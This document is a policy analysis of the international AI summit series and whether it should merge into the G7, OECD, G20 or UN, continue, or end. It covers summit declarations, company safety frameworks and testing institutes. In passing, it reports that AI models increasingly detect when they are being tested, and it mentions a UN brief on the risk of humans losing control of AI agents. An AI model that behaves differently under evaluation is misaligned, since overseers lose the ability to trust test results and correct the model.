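# Merging the AI Summits into the G7, OECD, G20 or UN, or Ending Them

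## The AI summits and the forums that could absorb them

The AI summits are international meetings where government leaders, ministers, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The summits have no founding treaty and no agreed end date. Several older bodies have also taken up AI, chiefly the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20 and the United Nations. A government that sends people to all of them may reasonably ask whether the summits should continue on their own, move into one of those forums, or stop.

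### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain planned a small meeting. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise it, said around 100 ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society representatives would attend, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The venue had little room, and the organisers wanted to limit the subject to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability so far. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such systems and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

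The signatories did not set up an organisation. All they wrote about the future was that they looked forward "to meeting again in 2024", and they treated later summits as one channel among several, alongside "existing international fora". Some of the bodies that might now absorb the series attended the first summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as guests the OECD, the UN and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that has since joined the OECD's AI work. A week after the summit, British ministers told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual" summit within six months and that France would host the next one in person.

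The Seoul meeting of May 2024 grew a little beyond that plan, with leaders meeting by video on the first day and ministers meeting in person on the second, as China Daily reported. The word "safety" dropped out of the name, and leaders now gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with it as goals. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces two lists of signatories, neither of which includes China. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that still dealt at length with severe risks from frontier AI. Only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration: the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore.

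France changed the series most. It renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit, added subjects such as jobs, culture and energy, and used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Shortly before the event, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, reported that about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people had been invited, and predicted that safety would remain a core part of the programme. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who went to Paris, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the hosts had "excised" discussion of risk, and that participants had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He was disappointed because he wanted the Bletchley agenda to survive, but the final statement partly supports his account. Its one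 short paragraph on trust and safety commends the earlier summits and then turns to information integrity and transparency.

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign that statement. A British government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The American motive is less certain. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the wording on diversity and inclusivity deterred the Trump administration, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the two governments had very different reasons. This matters for a merger because no single change of wording or venue would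 obviously have satisfied both. CSIS counts 61 countries and blocs as signatories, while the copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Canadian list.

India's AI Impact Summit, the first in a developing country, followed in February 2026. Delegates came from over 100 countries, and panels covered the use of AI in finance, healthcare and farming. The New Delhi Declaration omitted frontier AI, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, noted in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The US delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI. Eighty-six countries backed a call for safe and robust AI, according to a headline accompanying La Télé's Swiss news report *Sommet sur l’IA 2027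 à Genève* (2026).

| Summit | Date | Host | Attendance | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | About 100 people planned; 27 invited governments | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | At least 27 governments and the EU; leaders by video, ministers in person | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU |
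| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Participants from over 100 countries; nearly 1,000 people invited | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries and blocs, without the US and UK |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | Delegates from over 100 countries, with more than 20 heads of state | New Delhi Declaration: 86 countries |

In a little over two years, the summits grew from a hundred people in a country house to delegations from half the world's states, and their official texts no longer covered the subject that had set them apart. A much larger meeting on AI in general looks more like what the other forums already do.

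### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Neither mentions frontier systems, although the office says the framework is open enough to include new developments.

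Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of coordinating the 2027 Geneva summit as the Swiss government's delegate. The ministry for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparatory work. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about six million francs and rules out any influence of sponsors on the agenda or the political outcomes. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls the budget rather small. The cost is a poor argument for merger because six million francs is little money for a state, though the figure leaves out what the other delegations spend. The time of ministers and senior officials is probably the scarcer resource.

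The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. Swiss President Guy Parmelin named it as the next host when he announced the 2027 Geneva summit while in New Delhi, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Emirati state news agency, in Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), reports that the Emirates will also co-chair the 2027 summit. The Swiss announcements do not mention co-chairing, though Parmelin did speak of working with the Emirates.

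### Why the question of merger is hard to settle

Unlike a treaty organisation, the AI summits have no members who could vote to end them and no permanent staff who could hand over the files. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a University of Oxford memo with 30 contributors, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write that governments choose hosts ad hoc and each host shapes the agenda. They think this informality helped at first, because a head of government will put more effort into a meeting that suits the country's own priorities. They also wanted more structure: a small core staff that stays on from one summit to the next, hosts chosen two years ahead, and a separate track on the most advanced AI systems for the countries and companies most important to those systems.

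Little of this has happened, except that hosts are now named earlier. In an update under the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Some of the people behind both papers have worked closely with the summits, among them Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the expert report on AI risks that the Bletchley meeting commissioned. Those ties make their admission that the structure is weak more credible, but their preference for keeping the series needs independent support.

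No body can currently merge the AI summits into another forum or end them, as the way Switzerland became host shows. The Swiss government volunteered in January 2026 after working closely with India, and in the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) it left the final decision to the summit in New Delhi. A host offers, the current host agrees, and the other governments attend. A merger would take several separate decisions: the next host would have to give up its turn or convert it, no other government could step in, and the receiving forum would have to accept the work under its own rules. Even then, a dissatisfied government could invite others to a new AI summit the following year. The Geneva summit is already funded and the Emirates have committed to hosting, so 2029 is the first year without an announced host and the first in which the series could end without anyone withdrawing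 an offer.

The crowded calendar of AI meetings adds pressure to decide whether to merge or end the summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) lists the meetings of roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026. G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies at Évian in France, the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to all member states, a UN agency held a separate AI summit in the same city, and China prepared its own world conference in Shanghai. Velasco, Martinet and their co-authors had warned before the Paris summit that parallel efforts could draw political attention away from the summits. The Paris signatories promised to align AI governance efforts and avoid duplication. Their statement ended with a list of upcoming AI events that omitted the next summit in the series.

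### The four forums

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. One member holds the presidency each year and sets the agenda. That member's officials do most of the work because the group has no permanent secretariat.

The OECD is a treaty organisation of nearly forty countries, most of them wealthy democracies. Its members set its programme in a council, and a permanent staff of a few thousand people in Paris carries it out.

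The G20 consists of 19 large economies, including China, India and all of the G7, plus the EU and the African Union. It too has no permanent staff and a one-year presidency that sets the agenda. The presidency rotates among regional groups of countries.

The United Nations has 193 member states. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, which sets the UN's tasks by resolution. The UN also has a large permanent secretariat and specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

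Membership narrows the options. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, seven belong to the G7, 15 to the G20, 16 to the OECD and all 28 to the UN. China is outside the G7 and the OECD, so if the summits merged into either, they would lose the feature that most impressed people in 2023, American and Chinese signatures on the same statement about frontier risk. The G20 includes both countries but not the next two hosts, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which would be handing their summit to a group they can attend only as guests. The UN leaves nobody out, but it is difficult to get 193 governments to agree on anything specific. The OECD and the UN also have permanent staff who can keep a project going between meetings, whereas a G7 or G20 project depends heavily on whether the next presidency cares about it.

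### Merger, closure, lapse and continued separation

Four outcomes are possible, and people often use the words for them loosely.

- Merger: an existing forum takes over the summits' work and the political attention that goes with them, and no separate summit takes place.
- Closure: governments end the series deliberately and assign its unfinished work to named bodies.
- Lapse: no government hosts the next summit, and the series ends without a decision or a handover.
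- Continued separation: the summits go on as their own series, whether in their present form or with reforms such as a small secretariat.

Merger and closure both end the summits, but after a merger, leaders or ministers still take up the same questions in another forum. Closure ends the high-level meeting, and the summits' pieces may go to several bodies, some of them purely technical. Lapse is the only one of the four that requires no effort, so it is more likely than its lack of advocates would suggest.

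Holding two meetings back to back counts as continued separation. The UN Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the ITU's AI for Good summit ran there from 7 to 10 July, so delegates could attend both on one trip. But the Dialogue worked under a General Assembly resolution, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, while the ITU ran AI for Good on its own programme with the Swiss government as co-convener. Neither gave up anything to the other. In a merger, the ITU would have cancelled AI for Good and passed its programme to the Dialogue. In 2027, the Dialogue moves to New York in May, and AI for Good will take place alongside the Geneva AI summit in June, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

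## What the summits produce and which of it still needs them

Since 2023 the AI summits have produced leaders' declarations, two sets of promises by AI companies, a scientific report on AI risks and a network of government testing institutes. They also bring heads of government and the chief executives of AI companies together about once a year. Much of this would continue without another summit, because national governments and companies already run and pay for it.

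### The leaders' declarations

The host government drafts a declaration and negotiates it with its guests. The declaration is not binding, so it is useful mostly for the work it starts. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the Bletchley Declaration led to the scientific report, and the Seoul Declaration called for a larger network of safety institutes.

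The latest declaration, from New Delhi in February 2026, contains less that another body would need to take over. IAPS, the American think tank that analysed the meeting, called it "notably mild" and found that its largely aspirational language came from past UN resolutions. If the summits stopped, governments could easily adopt such a text at the UN. A text like Bletchley's would be harder to replace, because it is still the only summit declaration on frontier risk that both China and the United States have signed. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, and the United States did not sign the Paris statement.

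### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Most of the big American developers signed, as did Mistral in France and eventually three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. British officials were still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

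Each company agreed to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before release, to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back down, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). All of this had to go into a public document, usually called a safety framework. Companies had to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

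The date made the promise easy to check, because on the opening day in Paris anyone could look up which companies had published a framework while their executives were meeting the governments they had made the promise to. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had frameworks before Seoul. By March 2025, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve. The nine new ones were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The number then seems to have stopped rising, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) still counted twelve in December in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

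The companies published nine frameworks in ten months and none in the next nine, which suggests that the deadline worked. But they were also under pressure from the EU, which was drafting a code of practice in the same period that asks developers for safety frameworks. Velasco and colleagues, who want the series to continue, argue that the EU code built on the Seoul commitments. If so, the summits deserve some credit for both sources of pressure, though it is hard to say how much.

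### How well the companies kept their promises

Eight of the twenty signatories have no framework for severe risks, according to METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six have published no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. So all three Chinese signatories missed the deadline, as did one of the two from the United Arab Emirates, the host of the 2028 summit.

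The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Ten had not. The group also graded how good the policies were, in its own judgement. Six organisations got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. Meta and xAI are among both METR's twelve companies with frameworks and the Midas Project's ten that fell short, because publishing a document was only part of the commitments.

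Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not very surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most could do much better now.

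The wording of the companies' safety frameworks is more worrying than their scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and all twelve score below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The central promise in Seoul was to stop if a model crossed a threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether a company kept that promise if they don't know where the threshold is. The paper also found that some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

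Companies have kept revising their frameworks without any request from a summit. The version history in METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and three more versions by the end of May. Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will follow it. Meta released its most advanced downloadable models without a public assessment against its own framework, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that periodically grades AI companies, gave xAI a failing grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) even though xAI has a framework. Mistral, which has none, came last.

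The biggest change since Paris is that legislators have turned part of the promise into law. Stelling and colleagues describe two cases. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The California rule also gives companies a reason to promise little, since they can violate only the commitments they write down. Still, for companies under either set of rules, the frameworks no longer depend on a summit.

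The New Delhi summit set no new deadline for the frameworks. AI developers signed a separate text there, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, agreeing to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and local contexts. IAPS considers this a retreat from Seoul. The work could be useful, particularly in countries whose languages developers have neglected, but it has little to do with severe risks, and a company could do all of it without a summit.

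### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them, but makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts who comment on the drafts. The list of nominators in the second edition includes China but not the United States (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

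Britain commissioned the report and still provides most of its secretariat. Nine of the fourteen staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and was still doing so in February 2026, more than two years after Bletchley.

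The International AI Safety Report has followed the summit calendar. An interim version came out for Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. But the report does not need a summit to be published. Two shorter updates came out between the full editions, the second announced in a press release from the International AI Safety Report. Researchers also use the report for their own purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a scientific conference in Singapore, draws on it.

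Without summits the report would lose an audience. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote in a foreword that the New Delhi meeting would showcase it, and few other events gather so many ministers who work on AI. The loss would be fairly small, since Bengio could present the findings elsewhere. A cut in British funding would damage the report more than ending the summits would.

### The network of institutes

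After Bletchley, several governments set up institutes to test advanced AI models, which formed a network to develop common methods. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls the network one of the summits' "most tangible policy innovations". Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, and co-led a session at the UN Global Dialogue, so Finlay has no particular stake in the summit series.

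The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The network's new name drops "safety", the word JD Vance had dismissed in Paris, but the institutes' purpose is still to measure and evaluate advanced models.

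The network also depends heavily on Britain. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the British institute as the only well-resourced one and says that it leads or co-leads many of the network's activities. Its staff have tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks and for the ability to manipulate people. Testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation, which the American government can obstruct. In October 2026, *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Washington had dropped a request for American companies to withhold new models from the British institute. The newsletter is a thin source, but the episode shows that the network needs American consent as well as British money. It could lose either whether or not a summit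 takes place.

### The attention of leaders and chief executives

Attention is the hardest product to measure and the one that depends most on holding a summit. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the heads of state in New Delhi. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the organisers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. Velasco and colleagues argue that such attention also has effects inside companies, because a promise to heads of government strengthens the position of staff who work on safety. That is plausible, but their memo offers little direct evidence.

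The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, sent less senior or smaller delegations in 2026. Vice President Vance had spoken for the United States in Paris, but Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, led its delegation in New Delhi. A vice minister led the Chinese delegation, which was smaller than the one in Paris, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

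The Indian hosts also asked little of the executives who came. IAPS reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Yet the company commitments dealt with usage data and languages. India used the summit to announce more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, as France had announced private investment in Paris. Countries will probably keep offering to host summits that help them attract money, whatever happens to the summits' work on risk.

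The G7 leaders' lunch with AI executives at Évian in June 2026 showed that leaders can meet these executives without a separate AI summit. But China and most of the countries that attended the New Delhi summit are not members of the G7.

| Product | Who runs and pays for it | Last delivered | If no summit took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declarations | The host government | February 2026, New Delhi | They would end, though other forums could adopt similar texts |
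| Seoul safety commitments | The companies; METR and others track them | Twelve frameworks by March 2025, with revisions since | Existing frameworks would continue, some of them under EU or Californian rules; there would be no common deadline for the rest |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the UK government, with Mila sharing the secretariat | February 2026, second edition | It could continue for as long as Britain or a successor paid |
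| Institute network | National governments, with Britain doing much of the work | Still active in 2026 | It would continue, subject to national budgets and access to models |
| New Delhi company commitments | The companies | Signed in February 2026 | Companies could carry them out on their own |
| Attention of leaders and executives | The host and the visiting delegations | February 2026, New Delhi | The G7 could keep part of it, without China and most other countries |

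### Has the original purpose faded?

The summits' original purpose was to reach agreement on the risks of frontier AI. Some people say that purpose has faded, and what to do next depends on why. If governments have reached agreement, they could reasonably end the summits. If later hosts abandoned the purpose, a more interested host might revive it. If other bodies took it over, a merger would mostly formalize what has already happened.

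In 2023 governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The case that they have done so rests on the *International AI Safety Report*, which now has two editions, with contributions from experts in China, India, the EU and many other places. Governments also have institutes that can test models, which hardly existed before Bletchley. But leaders wanted the evidence to make decisions, and so far it is not reassuring. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested. In a foreword to the same edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and IT, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature". A scientific assessment of frontier AI also goes out of date within months, so governments need to keep commissioning new ones.

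The evidence that later hosts abandoned the purpose is much stronger. The Paris statement gave safety one short paragraph, and *Beyond the Binary* notes that the summit produced no unified approach to the safety of advanced AI. The New Delhi Declaration left the subject out. IAPS, whose main concern is severe risk, and Alanoca and Okolo, who care more about the exclusion of civil society, both conclude that the series has moved away from safety. Because their priorities differ, they had no obvious shared motive for reaching that conclusion. In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues had already warned that the early summits benefited from hosts who knew the field and that later hosts might know it less well.

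India's case suggests that a lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. In the same foreword, Vaishnaw noted that the report highlights model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments as practical ways to reduce serious failures. Companies had promised much the same in Seoul. His government evidently knew of these ideas but did not put them in the declaration. The subject has also survived at the summits' side events. Alanoca and Okolo describe how events such as AI Safety Connect have become more formal meeting places for people who work on AI ethics and safety. These events would need another venue if the summits ended.

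The scientific part of the summits' purpose has begun to move to other bodies. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to frontier risks so that it would complement the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which was expected to look at AI more broadly. The two soon overlapped. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced its first thematic brief, published in September 2026, on the risk of humans losing control of AI agents. Bengio co-chairs the panel, and his report also has a chapter on loss of control. Finlay thinks that work on the British-funded report, the Singapore research agenda and a planned report from the Global South has gone on largely in isolation, and wants the UN to connect them.

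Less of the summits' political work has moved to other bodies. The EU and California have rules for companies that do business there, and the G7 has a code of conduct for developers from its Hiroshima Process. But Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI promised safety frameworks to the governments behind the Seoul summit. The scientists on the UN panel and in Singapore have no authority to ask these companies where those frameworks are. The hosts in New Delhi could have asked but chose other subjects.

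## How to tell duplication from useful overlap

Most of the countries that went to New Delhi in February 2026 discussed AI again at the UN in July, and some of them did so a third time in Shanghai. It is tempting to conclude that at least one of these meetings is redundant. But two meetings can share countries and topics and still do different work, so the comparison has to be more exact. It should cover four things:

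- Participants: which governments come, how senior their delegates are, and whether companies take part.
- Subjects: what people discuss, in enough detail to separate AI for farming from the loss of human control over an advanced model.
- Type of output: a declaration, a company's promise, a technical standard, a treaty or a sale.
- Timing: when the meetings take place and how often.

Two forums duplicate each other only if they have the same participants, subjects and type of output. Timing is not part of the test, because meetings can do the same job or different jobs however far apart they are held. Timing does affect the cost of attending both and whether one meeting can use the other's results.

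Child safety shows how two bodies can work on the same subject without duplicating each other. According to Tanner and colleagues, G7 leaders called for a safer digital space for minors in June 2026, and three weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. The G7's seven rich countries are trying to harmonise their own rules, whereas Guterres wants a promise from everyone. One of the two efforts would have been redundant if both had asked the same companies for the same pledge.

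*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published comparison of this kind. It scores fifteen AI governance bodies and texts on who may join, how much formal machinery they have and what they emphasise. The emphasis score is the sum of the scores for sovereignty, development and openness minus those for rights and safety, so it can range from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act gets −2, the Bletchley summit −1 and the UN Global Dialogue 0.

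That zero is a problem for anyone considering a merger, because a forum that stresses both development and safety gets the same score as one that stresses neither, though only the first could take over the summits' work on risk. The paper is still useful for comparing membership, but it leaves out the G20 and the Paris and New Delhi summits, and it does not compare outputs or dates.

### Twelve meetings in twenty-two months

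Six forums each hold two main meetings between February 2026 and November 2027: the AI summits, the G7, the G20, the UN Global Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and the World AI Conference (WAIC). WAIC is an annual trade fair in Shanghai that the Chinese government combines with a high-level meeting on AI governance.

| Forum | Meetings | Participants | AI subjects in 2026 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
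| AI summits | New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026; Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Delegations from over 100 countries, with heads of government and chief executives | Uses of AI, languages and local contexts, investment | Non-binding declaration, company commitments, investment pledges |
| G7 | Évian, 15–17 June 2026; United States, 2027 | Leaders of seven countries and the EU; in 2026 also five partner countries and AI executives | Child safety, supply chains, incident sharing, infrastructure | Leaders' declarations |
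| UN Global Dialogue | Geneva, 6–7 July 2026; New York, May 2027 | All 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Opportunities, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, human rights and oversight | Summary that feeds into later UN consultations |
| AI for Good | Geneva, 7–10 July 2026; Geneva, June 2027 | Officials, engineers, companies and UN agencies | Testing, security of AI agents, deepfakes, energy, access | Work on standards, training, an exhibition |
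| World AI Conference | Shanghai, 17–20 July 2026; July 2027, if it keeps to its usual month | Officials from about 100 countries and organisations, mostly Chinese companies | Industry, open source, access, frontier models, AI agents | Chair's statement, sales, and in 2026 a founding treaty |
| G20 | Miami, December 2026; Manchester, November 2027 | Leaders of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Set by the presidency | Leaders' declaration |

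The count would be higher if it included preparatory meetings of ministers, a second UN forum on digital development that ran in Geneva from 6 to 10 July, and a week of Asia-Pacific meetings on AI that followed the Shanghai conference. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*, written before the Paris summit, also lists UNESCO's ethics summit and the World Economic Forum among the events competing for the same senior people.

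All five meetings in the table that had taken place by early December 2026 dealt in some way with infrastructure or energy. Access to AI for poorer countries was a main subject at every one except Évian. The safety of advanced systems was on the programme at the Dialogue, at AI for Good and in Shanghai, but the New Delhi Declaration left out frontier AI. By subject alone, the meetings overlap heavily, and the AI summits have lately contributed least on the topic they introduced.

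### Which of these meetings duplicate each other?

The New Delhi summit and the UN Global Dialogue come closest to duplicating each other. Both brought together companies, civil society and governments from every region, and both dealt mainly with the benefits of AI and who gets them. The summit's declaration also borrowed much of its language from UN resolutions.

Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, argues that the summits and the Dialogue differ in their output. The summits' declarations have uneven and unclear effects, whereas summaries of the Dialogue's sessions will feed into consultations among governments and then into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement behind the Dialogue. Governments could use that review to start work on a legal instrument. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI,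 so this is partly a defence of Oweke's own work, though Oweke admits that governments could also use the review to shut the Dialogue down. Until the review, which will take place between October 2027 and August 2028, both forums produce texts that nobody has to act on, and the difference in output is mostly still to come.

The two meetings differed more in who attended. Heads of state and leading chief executives went to New Delhi. The director of the White House science office led the American delegation there, while the United States sent only a senior adviser from the same office to the UN Dialogue. The summit itself therefore did not duplicate UN work, although the New Delhi Declaration did.

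The Dialogue and AI for Good do different work, although they met in the same exhibition centre and shared a day. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026) reports that the ITU also helps to run the Dialogue's secretariat. At AI for Good, engineers work on technical standards and benchmarks and demonstrate robots, while diplomats at the Dialogue discuss how governments should cooperate. Merging the two would save some hotel nights, but little of either event's work would fit into the other's programme.

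Shanghai and AI for Good are more alike, because both combine an exhibition with talks on helping developing countries, but the Shanghai conference is far more commercial. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports over 400,000 visitors and intended purchases of 20.36 billion yuan, about $3 billion. Few large American technology companies took part, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

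In 2023 the AI summits would have passed this test easily. Velasco pointed out that no other major forum concentrated on the most advanced AI. The overlap has grown since then, partly because the UN and China set up new forums and partly because each summit host added subjects that other forums already covered. A future host could reverse some of this overlap by narrowing the agenda. Oweke sees early signs that the 2027 Geneva summit will return to safety and security, but the published Swiss priorities only partly support this.

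### The load on a small delegation

For a large foreign ministry, twelve meetings are a nuisance. For a small one they may take up most of the time of the only people who understand the subject. A rough estimate is possible for a country outside the G7 and G20 that wants to attend everything open to it, which means eight of the twelve meetings. It rests on these assumptions:

- The country sends two officials, who stay for the whole programme and travel for a day each way.
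- Each meeting takes another ten working days in the capital, shared between them, to prepare positions and write reports.
- Meetings in 2027 last as long as those in 2026, except that the Geneva summit keeps to its announced two days, which fall within the four days of AI for Good.

The eight meetings then require six trips, because each of the two pairs in Geneva needs only one trip. Each official spends 25 days in meetings and 12 travelling. For two officials that makes 74 days, and preparation adds 80. The total of 154 working days is nearly eight months of one person's time, or about a third of a post over the period.

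Ending the AI summits would save 36 of those days, a little under a quarter. The trip to New Delhi takes 16, and preparing for the two summits takes 20. The Geneva summit requires no extra travel because the officials would be there for AI for Good anyway. The ten days of preparation are a guess, but halving or doubling them hardly changes the share. Skipping Shanghai in both years would save more, at 44 days.

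Merging the AI summits into another forum would save less time than ending them. If their work moved to the UN Global Dialogue, for example, someone would still have to prepare for it, and the saving could shrink to the 16 days of the New Delhi trip, about a tenth. The burden on small countries is real, but it is a better argument for holding meetings back to back than for a merger. Meetings scheduled close together can also overlap. On 7 July 2026 the Dialogue, AI for Good and the UN's digital development forum all met in Geneva, and two officials could not follow all three.

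### The dispute over a single institution

Researchers were debating whether to centralise AI governance before the first AI summit. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in older agreements on trade, the environment and weapons. They use "centralising" to mean putting the oversight of a set of AI issues under a single global institution.

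They find two clear gains from merging institutions. The first is power, as with the World Trade Organization, whose rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might conflict with them. The second is lower cost, because countries travel to fewer meetings, report to fewer bodies and fund fewer secretariats. Poorer states and civil society groups benefit most, because they are the first to drop out when there are too many meetings.

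A central body risks being slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. A central body may also be brittle, because once governments have put everything into one institution, a bad design or captured leadership damages all of it. And an institution usually has to choose between many members and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left.

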